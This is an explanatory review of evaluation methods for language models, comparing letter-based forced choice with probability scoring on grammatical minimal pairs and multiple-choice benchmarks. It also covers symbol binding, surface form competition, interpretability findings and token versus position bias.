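Developmental psychologists have long had a similar problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, well before they can say the name, so a test that requires speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists use "task demands" to mean the difficulties a test adds beyond the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that such demands would lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models' scores.

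The study tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, it compared the probabilities the models gave to the sentences in each pair with their answers to a prompt that requested "1" or "2", and it presented each pair in both orders. It made a similar comparison for word prediction. Two further tests, on number patterns and trick questions, compared answers the models wrote freely with the most probable of several fixed answers. The models did not choose by letter in these two tests, so the results provide little evidence about A/B prompting.

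The gap between the methods tended to shrink as models grew. The evidence for this was fairly strong for word prediction (p = 0.005) and much weaker for grammar (p = 0.046). On grammar, the gap barely changed for two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, because their prompted answers stayed close to 50% at every size tested. Hu and Frank suspect that Pythia behaved differently because its training set was about a tenth the size of the others.

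Training had a similar effect to size. When Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B at ten points in its training, its direct word predictions levelled off early while its prompted ones kept improving. They couldn't repeat this for grammar because even the finished model did poorly with the prompt.

A plausible explanation is that larger and better-trained models handle the added steps more reliably, but the experiments don't show which step improves. A small model that scores 50% may have misunderstood the instruction, failed to compare the sentences or lost track of which number belonged to which sentence. Size alone doesn't remove the gap, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 still scored 15 points lower with A/B prompting than with LP on the Chinese pairs.

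### Connecting an option with its symbol

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) named the fourth step symbol binding, the ability to associate an option with the symbol that stands for it. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 answers "A" when the options are pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and still answers "A" when pizza and French beans swap places.

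Their test gives the model each question with the options in every possible order. The score is the share of orders in which the model picks the option it chooses most often. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a model that picks the same option in 18 of them scores 75%. A model that always answers "A" gets the lowest possible score, 25%, because each option is under A in a quarter of the orders. A model that chose at random would score higher, at roughly 35%, because it would pick some option more often than the others by chance.

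Robinson and colleagues ran this test on 100 science questions. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, both of which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, chose the same option most consistently. GPT-3 scored about half as high. GPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, and a smaller InstructGPT model all scored close to 25%, which suggests they were more likely choosing a fixed letter than guessing at random.

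The test doesn't isolate symbol binding as well as intended. It is described as independent of how well a model does the task, and a model can indeed be consistently wrong. But a model with no idea of the answer has little evidence to outweigh its preference for a letter, so the option it chooses will change with the order even if it connects symbols and options perfectly.

They then compared letter answers with scoring, where the researcher measures how probable each answer text is after the question. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for scoring, shows the best of three variants for each model.

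| Questions | GPT-3: scoring | GPT-3: letter | InstructGPT: scoring | InstructGPT: letter | Codex: scoring | Codex: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 76.4 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m (reading comprehension) | 57.2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

GPT-3 lost 6 to 16 points when it answered with a letter, while the two models with better symbol binding gained 13 to 23. With worked examples in the prompt, Codex did 9.7 points better with letters than with scoring, on average across 20 datasets. Scoring did better on four of the datasets, three of which tend to have short answers, often a single word.

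Answering with a letter has an advantage partly because it depends less on how the answers are worded. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalisation of the answer texts, Codex lost an average of 12.4 points when the texts were scored and only 1.3 when it answered with a letter. Minimal pairs leave little room for this advantage because their two sentences have nearly the same wording.

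### What happens inside the model

Researchers have also looked for these steps inside models. All the models here are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads, which are parts of a layer, copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Any information that affects the letter must therefore reach the token just before the answer.

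Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. On a broad test of knowledge with four options, the 7-billion-parameter version got 26% right when scored by letter and 32% when scored by answer text. The 70-billion version got 68% and 65%. They also tested the models on a task that needed no knowledge, which was to pick the option identical to a given fragment of a word. Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones spread their probability over the four letters, so they could produce a letter as the answer but could not match the correct option to its letter.

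In the largest model, Lieberum and colleagues identified attention heads that carry information from the text of the correct option to the last token. Other heads, which they named "correct letter" heads, use that information to find the matching label and raise that letter's probability. Each label comes before its option in the prompt, so the numbers stored at "B" can't contain a judgment of the text that follows it. The heads that attend to "B" must generally get that judgment from elsewhere, which suggests that the model selects an option before it finds the letter. Lieberum and colleagues did not verify every connection, and they note that a later label could hold information about earlier options.

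The correct letter heads seem to find the label partly by its position in the list, such as second, and partly by which letter it is. When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, their simplified description of these heads explained only a third to a half of the effect on the model's answers.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, tested symbol binding separately from knowledge with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested named the colour perfectly when it could write the word. Many were also perfect or nearly perfect when they answered with letters, though they made many mistakes on harder questions. OLMo 7B's accuracy with letters stayed near chance until somewhere between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when it rose to nearly 100%. The model still did badly on harder datasets at that point,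 so it had learned the format before it could answer their questions.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used activation patching to find where the letter comes from. They ran a model on two versions of a question with different correct letters, copied the internal numbers from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checked whether the answer changed. In the tuned OLMo 7B, layer 24 of 32 had the decisive effect, mostly through one attention head. The probability of the letter rose a few layers later. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the prompt's labels only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the correct option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

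Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, found a similarly sudden change in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They read off the ranking of the letters at each layer. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on common-sense questions jumped from 26% just before layer 25 to 87% at that layer, and was 86% at the final layer. They conclude that the model essentially chooses its answer at layer 25. But their method detects only a preference among letters, so it would miss a choice the model had already made in another form.

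*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can choose an option before it chooses a letter. Wong and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the winning option from the internal numbers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on school science questions. The classifiers succeeded at the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer". Wong and colleagues then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place. At that line break, the classifiers could still identify the position of the winning option but not its letter. Close to the answer, the reverse was true.

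The winner can be read from the model's internal numbers, but the model may not use them in that form. Wong and colleagues found that copying the relevant part of these numbers from one run to another had little effect on the letter at the line break, but a strong effect at the last token before the answer. They propose that the model converts its earlier choice into a letter only once the prompt calls for an answer. In another of their experiments, however, a signal marking each option as correct or incorrect transferred better between prompts when they matched options by letter than when they matched them by text, so the early stage may depend partly on the labels.

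Models that reason in writing before they answer need separate study. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on four-option questions. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a classifier predicted the final letter 29% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common letter (27%). Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the classifier identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30%. A letter that researchers can read from inside a model may therefore be the next one it will write rather than its final answer.

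None of these experiments on internal mechanisms used minimal pairs, and Wiegreffe and colleagues traced only questions that the models answered correctly. They show how a model gets the letter right, but not how often it picks the right sentence and then gives the wrong letter. A rough calculation shows how often that would have to happen to explain the results of Ide and colleagues. Suppose a model identifies the better sentence with probability $k$, connects it with its letter with probability $b$, and otherwise gives a letter at random:

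$$\text{accuracy} = bk + \frac{1-b}{2}$$

Yi-1.5 scored 87.4% with in-template LP on the Chinese pairs and 74.2% with A/B prompting. If the first figure is used for $k$, $b$ is about 0.65, so the model would have to lose the connection between sentence and letter in about 35% of pairs. That seems high for a 34-billion-parameter model, since much smaller ones almost never lost it on the colour questions. But the colour prompts included three worked examples, and the connection may be harder to make when two options differ by a single word. If these differences don't explain the 35%, most of the loss in accuracy probably comes earlier, when the model judges and compares two sentences in the same input. Asking it to write out the better sentence instead of a letter would help to test this. If accuracy stayed near 74%, the letter would be an unlikely cause.

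## When the letter format does better than scoring

Scoring methods avoid letter preference but make other errors, because the probability of a text depends on more than whether it is right. Different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, and text that a model would rarely write gets a low probability even when it is right. These problems matter little for the pairs in BLiMP but a great deal for other material.

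### Several wordings of one answer

Suppose a question asks what a person should use to get fully under water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice, but a model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list, and little to the rarer phrase "whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then score higher. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) names the problem after its cause, which is that all the wordings of an idea compete for a limited amount of probability. In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3 correctly scores "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but scores "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

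Their correction compares the probability of an answer after the question with its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{question}) - \log P(y \mid \text{neutral text})$$

A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity roughly cancels out. This correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday objects. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most likely continuation of a passage, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while dividing the log probability by length instead raised it to 77.2%. The best scoring rule varies between datasets, so a researcher who avoids letters still has to choose one.

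Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition between wordings, using questions about cause and effect. One question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Normally, the researcher scores each cause after the same opening. "It was 3 AM" then has a log probability of about −16, and the equally good "it was 3:30AM" about −20. In the reversed version, the researcher scores the same ending, "the bar closed", after each cause, so there is only one wording to score. Its log probability is about −12 after either of the two times.

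The paper concludes that competition is the main reason why plain probability does badly, but its overall results are less clear than the example. Across eight models, the reversal raised the accuracy of plain probability by only 0.7 points on average, and lowered the largest model's accuracy by 1.6 points. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may hide some of the benefit.

Competition also can't change the answer if all the text outside the list has less total probability than the gap between the two leading options, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023). For example, if those options have 50% and 25%, and everything outside the list has 20%, moving the whole 20% to the second option would raise it to only 45%.

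Minimal pairs mostly avoid the problem. "Kayla finds these casseroles disgusting" takes probability away from both "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the version with the agreement error. This is one reason scoring works better for grammar than for questions whose options have different meanings.

### Emphasis, and text a model would rarely write

*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of Romanian minimal pairs, uses a score called SLOR to correct for rare words and length. SLOR takes the log probability the model gives a sentence, subtracts the log probability the words would have based on their frequency alone, and divides by the sentence's length. This kind of correction can't help when two sentences contain the same unusual symbols in different places.

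Pasternak's *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, from October 2026, studies exactly that kind of pair. Its subject is emphasis, which can decide whether a sentence fits its context. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", only the first of these answers sounds right:

- Phil gave a book to the SENATOR.
- Phil gave a BOOK to the senator.

Both sentences are grammatical, and the second would be a good answer to a question about what Phil gave the senator. Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of this kind. They cover answers to questions, sentences with "only", "too" or words such as "usually", and two kinds of contrast. Each pair appears with eight kinds of emphasis, including capitals, bold and italics, for a total of 2,256 test items. The contexts contain no emphasis.

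The study tested 17 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with three methods:

- **Scoring** compares the log probabilities of the two sentences as continuations of the context.
- **Forced choice** is A/B prompting with a question about which sentence is better in the context. Pasternak showed every pair in both orders, added the log probabilities of the two right letters and compared the total with that of the two wrong letters, which cancels a constant lean.
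- **Yes/No scoring** asks about one sentence at a time, and whether it is acceptable in the context.

Scoring beat chance in every model, and in the small models it beat both kinds of prompt. Prompting generally improved with model size, as Hu and Frank had found for other tasks. Forced choice beat scoring significantly in five of 34 comparisons (17 models with two prompts each). The margin was small for Qwen3.5 27B and wide for the three larger Gemma 4 models. The three highest accuracies came from forced choice: 95.3% and 91.7% for Gemma 4 31B with its two prompts, and 91.3% for Qwen3.5 27B. The wording of the prompt still mattered, since only one of the two prompts beat scoring for Gemma 4 12B and 26B.

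A model might also guess some answers correctly without the context, because emphasis falls more naturally on a noun than on "the". Pasternak repeated the test with the contexts removed. The larger models still did slightly better than chance, so some answers can be guessed from the pair alone, but their accuracy was far higher with the context.

Pasternak suggests that scoring suffers because models seldom add emphasis unless asked. The resulting penalty cancels out if it is the same for both sentences, but not if it depends on where the emphasis falls. Suppose a model gives the start of bold type a log probability of −9 before "book" and −7 before "senator" because it more often emphasises the end of a sentence. When the context calls for emphasis on "book", the wrong sentence starts with an advantage of 2. In forced choice, both sentences appear in the prompt with the emphasis already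 marked, so the model doesn't have to produce it.

To test this explanation, Pasternak ran a second experiment that replaced the usual emphasis marks with ten random strings of symbols, such as "#:%" before the emphasised word and "%:#" after it. Scoring stayed above chance in every model, so the models' ability to recognise emphasis isn't limited to familiar marks. But scoring lost more accuracy than forced choice in nearly every model, and the number of cases in which forced choice significantly beat it rose from five to twelve. Scoring often started higher and so had further to fall, but a regression that allowed for starting accuracy gave the same result. This is good evidence that forced choice works better than scoring on unusual text, at least for emphasis.

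### Opposite results for Yes/No scoring

In Pasternak's first experiment, Yes/No scoring was the weakest method, and with random symbols it stayed close to 50%. For Ide and colleagues, it was the best of nine methods on BLiMP for five of the six models. The rule for deciding the answer can't explain the reversal. With $g$ for the good sentence and $b$ for the bad one, Pasternak counts a pair as correct if

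$$\log P(\text{Yes} \mid g) + \log P(\text{No} \mid b) > \log P(\text{Yes} \mid b) + \log P(\text{No} \mid g)$$

Moving the terms for each sentence to its own side gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid g)}{P(\text{No} \mid g)} > \log \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid b)}{P(\text{No} \mid b)}$$

The good sentence must have higher odds of "Yes" against "No" than the other sentence. This is equivalent to having the higher normalised probability of "Yes", the rule Ide and colleagues used. The two studies differ in several other ways.

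| Feature | Ide and colleagues | Pasternak |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the sentences in A/B prompts | One random order | Both orders, summed |
| Models | 34 to 70 billion parameters, from 2023 and 2024, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.6 to 35 billion parameters, from 2025 and 2026 |
| What is wrong with the worse sentence | It breaks a rule of grammar | It doesn't fit the context |
| A/B question | Which sentence is acceptable | Which sentence is better in the context |
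| Yes/No question | Whether the sentence is grammatically acceptable | Whether the sentence is acceptable in the context |
| Prompts per method | Five | Two |
| Text before a scored sentence | None, or a statement that it is acceptable | The context, with no such statement |

Presenting each pair of sentences in both orders helps A/B prompting but does not affect Yes/No scoring, so it can explain only part of the reversal. Its effect may also be modest, since removing the letter preference from Ide and colleagues' results would raise A/B accuracy by an estimated 1.8 points on average.

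The subject matter is a more likely cause of the low Yes/No scores. "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is a good English sentence, so a model that sees it alone may rate it acceptable even after the wrong question, and the probability of "Yes" may hardly differ between the two sentences. An agreement error is easier to reject without a comparison. The prompt's wording adds to the problem, because a model can rate one sentence as better and still rate both as acceptable. Pasternak accepts that better prompts might have helped Yes/No scoring.

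No study so far changes one of these features and keeps the others fixed. Running Pasternak's models and prompts on BLiMP would be a simple start. If Yes/No scoring recovered there, the subject matter would be the main cause. If it stayed low, the models or the prompts would be the more likely cause.

### Prompted judgments and a model's own probabilities

Prompting can also beat plain scoring on ordinary grammar. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 670 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 378 from linguistics articles. Five of their prompts showed both sentences, in both orders, and three asked about one sentence at a time. Prompting was more accurate than scoring for models with at least 70 billion parameters, and less accurate for smaller ones.

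If their regression measures model size in billions of parameters, it implies that accuracy with scoring rises from about 84% for the smallest model to 86% for the largest, while accuracy with prompting rises from about 76% to 93%.

However, the comparison used plain LP, and the choice of scoring method can change which format does better. For Llama-3-Instruct on BLiMP, A/B prompting did better than plain LP but worse than in-template LP. Neither Pasternak nor Song, Hu and Mahowald tried a template that tells the model what to judge, so their results show that letters can beat basic scoring, but not whether they beat the best scoring.

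Liu and Reiter asked each model about 1,184 pairs, 50 times per pair, and showed that strong models can reach high accuracy with forced choice. They didn't compare it with a scoring method, which would need sentence probabilities that commercial models such as Claude and GPT-4o don't provide. Their result therefore doesn't show that forced choice does better than the alternatives.

Two methods can both be accurate and still disagree about which pairs are hard. Song, Hu and Mahowald measured agreement between scoring and prompting with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for complete agreement, and found a value of about 0.25. If one method were right on 85% of pairs and another on 90%, and their errors were unrelated, they would choose the same sentence in 78% of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they would do so in 83.5%, so their errors would overlap only slightly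 more than expected by chance.

A simple correlation between judgments and probabilities can't show whether a model consults its own probabilities, because two similar models will give similar judgments even if neither has access to its own probabilities. Song, Hu and Mahowald therefore checked whether a model's judgments predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a very similar model. The OLMo models were especially useful because they include versions that differ only in the random order of their training data. Across all the pairs, one OLMo model's judgments correlated at about 0.36 with another's probabilities, almost exactly the same as with its own. A next-word prediction test also gave no sign of special access.

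Researchers disagree about whether higher accuracy makes a prompt a better measure of grammatical competence. Song, Hu and Mahowald conclude that models answer questions about grammar using separate knowledge from what they use to write. If they are right, a prompt with 95% accuracy could still be a poor measure of competence, because it would measure only the knowledge used to answer questions. Linguists such as Evelina Leivada and Vittoria Dentella argue that researchers should test models and people by the same methods, which favours asking for judgments.

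Pasternak offers a third view. A language model has to interpret its input and produce an output, and it may use different knowledge for each. If so, prompting would be closer to a test of comprehension and scoring closer to a test of production, and a full account of a model's abilities would need both. This is only a possibility, and the two tests overlap, because scoring also requires the model to read: the probability of each word depends on all the words before it. The random symbols are evidence against the idea that prompted judgments are only memorised facts about grammar, since no textbook describes those symbols as marking emphasis.

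Part of the disagreement disappears once the purpose is clear. A model's probabilities directly describe which sentences it tends to write, so researchers studying that tendency should use them. To find out whether a model will notice an error when a user asks about it, researchers should put the question to the model.

### Letters and option scoring in question answering

For questions about facts, the usual alternative to asking for a letter is to score the text of each option, as Robinson and colleagues did. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for evaluating base models, uses both methods on ten datasets and keeps the higher accuracy. The standard was meant to make published results comparable, since the method can change a model's score. Llama 3 8B, for example, had public scores of 60.2% from option scoring and 78.6% from letters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science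 questions.

Their rule reflects that the better method depends on a model's strength. Of the 15 models they tested, the weakest eight scored close to chance on ARC-Challenge with letters but above chance with option scoring. The strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with option scoring. The same change happens during training. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects with four options per question, one version of OLMo 7B answered at random with letters until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. After that, its letter accuracy rose above its option-scoring accuracy, which levelled off.

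Keeping the better of two results slightly inflates the score, because chance errors help decide which one is higher. With 1,000 questions and two independent methods that both have a true accuracy of 70%, the rule would add about 0.8 points. The inflation should be smaller in practice because both methods use the same questions. It is small compared with the 25-point gap between the two methods for Llama 3 70B.

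Developers have since kept the rule in some evaluations and changed it in others. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, applies it to all ten datasets. *Olmo 3* (2025) fixes a format for each task in advance, with option scoring for HellaSwag and letters for other tasks, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same set of tests. *OPEN-1B* (2026) keeps the better result for its ten-task average but reports a separate MMLU score from letters alone, to save computation. OLMo 2 1B scores 26.9% on that measure, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, even after training on 4 trillion tokens. That score probably reflects the letter format more than the model's knowledge, since the original OLMo 1B reached 33.4% with option scoring.

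Which format does better depends on the type of question as well as the model. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in 22 models, with no worked examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Task | Letters | Option scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 63.6 | 40.1 |
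| OpenBookQA | Science questions | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday objects | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | Continue a passage | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | Complete a practical instruction | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | Fill a gap in a sentence | 58.1 | 65.6 |

The letter format did better than scoring when the options answered a question, but worse when they continued a text. A question such as "Which of the following is renewable?" makes little sense without the list of options, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without it. When the options continue a text, the task matches what a language model learns to do in training.

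The 36-point deficit on HellaSwag probably overstates the weakness of the letter format. Lee and colleagues' example prompt consists of an unfinished passage, four lettered continuations and the word "Completion:", with no instruction to answer with a letter. Gu and colleagues begin their prompt with "Choose the best continuation:" and include five worked examples. On this dataset, letters caught up with option scoring for their stronger models. Lee and colleagues also found that examples narrowed the gap, though even ten often failed to close it.

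They then trained a small classifier to choose the format for each question, and report gains of 5.7 to 7.4 points over the better single format on the three continuation tasks. These gains may be inflated, because the classifier's input included "the index of the answer". If this means the right answer, the classifier could exploit a letter preference. For example, a model that always answers "A" in WinoGrande, which has two options, would get every question where A is right if the classifier chose the letter format for those questions and scoring for the rest. For Qwen3 0.6B, whose better single format reached 52.9%, this selection alone would give about 76%, compared with the reported 81.2%.

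### Whether dropping the letters would help on other tasks

Ide and colleagues suggest that choosing between identifiers such as A and B may be a poor way to use a model's knowledge in general, and that their methods without letters could improve results on other tasks. The evidence supports this for weak base models and for continuing a text. But when strong models answer questions, the usual method without letters does much worse than the letter format.

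Both groups tested base Llama 3 70B. On BLiMP, it did 7 points worse with A/B prompting than with in-template LP, but on ARC-Challenge it did about 25 points better with letters than with option scoring. The comparison isn't exact, since Gu and colleagues gave the model five worked examples and Ide and colleagues gave it none. But the model can connect letters with options well enough to answer most science questions, so a general inability to handle identifiers can't explain both results.

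Ide and colleagues recommend two methods other than option scoring. One of them, Yes/No scoring, would ask about each option separately, for example "Is this answer correct?" This would avoid competition between wordings, because the model would only have to produce "Yes" or "No". But the model still wouldn't see the other options, which could hurt its accuracy on questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers. None of these question-answering studies tested Yes/No scoring.

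Option scoring removes the letters and also stops the model from seeing the alternatives. A fairer test of the letters would show all the options and score the text of each one as the reply. If accuracy stayed near the level of the letter format, the letter format's advantage would come from seeing the alternatives, and the letters would add little.

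## Whether models prefer the letter or the place in the list

In an ordinary A/B prompt, A is always the first option and B the second. Mixtral's strong lean towards "A" on the English pairs may therefore have been a preference for the letter or for whichever sentence came first. Researchers call a preference for the letter "token bias" and a preference for the place "position bias", and use "selection bias" to cover both.

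If models favour a letter, changing or removing the labels should help. A preference for a place in the list would affect every two-sentence format, because one of the sentences has to come first.

### Four prompts that separate letter from place

Researchers have three ways to tell a preference for a letter from a preference for a place in the list. They can shuffle the labels, so that a list runs B, D, A, C, and check whether the preference follows the letter. They can remove the labels and have the model give the text of its choice, so that there is no letter to prefer. Or they can replace the labels with other symbols and check whether the preference remains.

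All three have side effects. A shuffled list looks odd, which can lower accuracy. Removing the labels changes the form of the answer as well as the list. New symbols often have a familiar order too. For example, "1" suggests first place as much as "A" does.

With two options, a complete test needs only four prompts, one for each combination of letter order and sentence order. Let $e$ be the evidence for the good sentence, $t$ the token bias towards A and $p$ the position bias towards first place, all in log-odds. In the simple model of A/B answers, the lean towards A is then $t + p$ when A comes first and $t - p$ when B does.

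| Prompt | First line | Second line | Log-odds of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: good sentence | B: bad sentence | $e + t + p$ |
| 2 | A: bad sentence | B: good sentence | $-e + t + p$ |
| 3 | B: good sentence | A: bad sentence | $-e + t - p$ |
| 4 | B: bad sentence | A: good sentence | $e + t - p$ |

The average of the four log-odds is $t$. Subtracting the last two from the first two and dividing by four gives $p$. The usual two orders, prompts 1 and 2, give only the sum $t + p$.

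In the earlier example, with evidence of 0.5 and a total lean towards A of 0.8, the model answered A in both of the usual orders. It does so however that 0.8 divides between letter and place. The other two prompts show the difference:

| Answers to prompts 1, 2, 3, 4 | Explanation |
|---|---|
| A, B, B, A | The model picks the good sentence every time |
| A, A, A, A | It follows the letter A ($t = 0.8$, $p = 0$) |
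| A, A, B, B | It follows the first place ($t = 0$, $p = 0.8$) |
| A, A, B, A | Both leans are at work ($t = p = 0.4$), and they cancel when B comes first |
| A, B, A, A | The model favours the letter A and the second place, and these cancel when A comes first |

In the last case, the model has two biases, but testing the ordinary prompt in both orders shows neither. The calculation assumes that the effects add up, and that the evidence is as strong when B comes before A as in the usual order.

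### The 2023 case for the letter

Zheng and colleagues released their study in 2023 and published it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. They tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the rest from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families, on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. In one test, they moved the right answer to the same letter in every MMLU question. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models.

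| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

Llama 30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo with the answers in their original order, and 3 points above it when every right answer was moved to A. This shows that the preference could be strong, but not whether it was for the letter or the place, because moving an answer to A also puts it first in the list.

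To find the cause, Zheng and colleagues shuffled and removed the labels. They measured the lean by the spread of recall. Recall for a letter is the model's accuracy on the questions where that letter is right, and the spread is the standard deviation of these accuracies, so it is zero if the model does equally well wherever the answer is. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Labels | Spread of recall, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Spread of recall, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
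|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| A, B, C, D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |

Shuffling put each letter in every place, so it should have evened out the model's recall across the letters if the model had favoured a place. The spread in recall hardly changed, but removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Zheng and colleagues concluded that token bias is the main cause of selection bias, and that position bias exists but is irregular, depending on the model and the task.

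They also cite the fact that the bias remains with other labels, such as numbers. This is weak evidence for token bias, because a preference for a place in the list would also remain if the labels changed.

Removing the letters had a less clear effect on the other models. On MMLU, the average spread over all 20 models fell by 6.4 points, from about 12.4 to about 6.0, so roughly half of it remained. For Llama 2 13B, the spread rose from 7.5 to 9.6 on MMLU and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC-Challenge. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two biases may have partly cancelled out in the ordinary prompt, as in the last row of the four-prompt example. They also cut the questions down to two options, which is the closest match to A/B prompting. Removing the letters then reduced the bias in most models, but again not in Llama 2 13B.

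The same experiment helps show how much letters add to accuracy when a model can see all the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well on all three benchmarks when it had to write out its chosen option as when it answered with a letter. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues listed the options and scored the text of each one, adjusted for length. Average accuracy across all 20 models was 2.1 to 7.0 points lower than with letters when the prompt had no worked examples, but 1.2 to 4.0 points higher when it had five. Much of the letter format's large advantage over option scoring on science questions may therefore come from showing the alternatives rather than from the letters.

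### The same test on other models

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, tested 11 models after moving the options together with their letters. The change in spread varied so much between models that they called such tests inconclusive. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols with no natural order, such as a section sign and a Cyrillic letter. Most models became more biased, so the preference can't come only from familiarity with A, B, C and D.

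When Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the rare symbols, the bias changed unpredictably. Some of this was probably noise, since the test used only three MMLU subjects with 100 questions each. With about 75 questions per place, each recall figure has a standard error of nearly 6 points. They say they couldn't determine how much the bias for symbols and the bias for places each contributed.

The full four-prompt design appears in *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from an ordinary prompt (prompt 1 in the table of four prompts) and swapped only the labels (prompt 3), whole lines with their labels attached (prompt 4), or only the option texts (prompt 2). They counted how often the model changed its choice of option. A model that follows the letter changes its choice when the labels swap, while a model that follows the place changes its choice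 when the lines swap. Both change their choice when the texts swap.

The table shows the percentage of choices that changed on WinoGrande, the gap-filling benchmark with two options. The Llama 2 models are the chat versions.

| Model | Labels swapped | Lines swapped | Texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |
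| PaLM 2 | 23.9 | 10.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1 | 45.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.1 | 29.8 | 40.5 |

The smallest Llama 2 model almost always chose the answer in the same place in the list, while the two larger ones tended to choose the same letter. The ordinary two orders don't distinguish these preferences, because all three models change their choice on essentially every question. The models were no more accurate than guessing on this benchmark, so they had almost no knowledge of the right answers to offset these preferences.

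The three commercial models, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo, were more sensitive to the order of the lines than to the labels in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was PaLM 2 on WinoGrande. This is hard to reconcile with token bias being the main cause in models generally.

### The 2026 evidence for the place

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied whether models can pass a legal exam without seeing the questions. The material came from a Ukrainian exam for judges, with four options per question. Ovcharov hid the question, showed only the options and asked for one label. In a test on 400 items, the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6:

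| Labels | Share choosing the first option | Share choosing the last option |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Digits | 9.0% | 31.0% |

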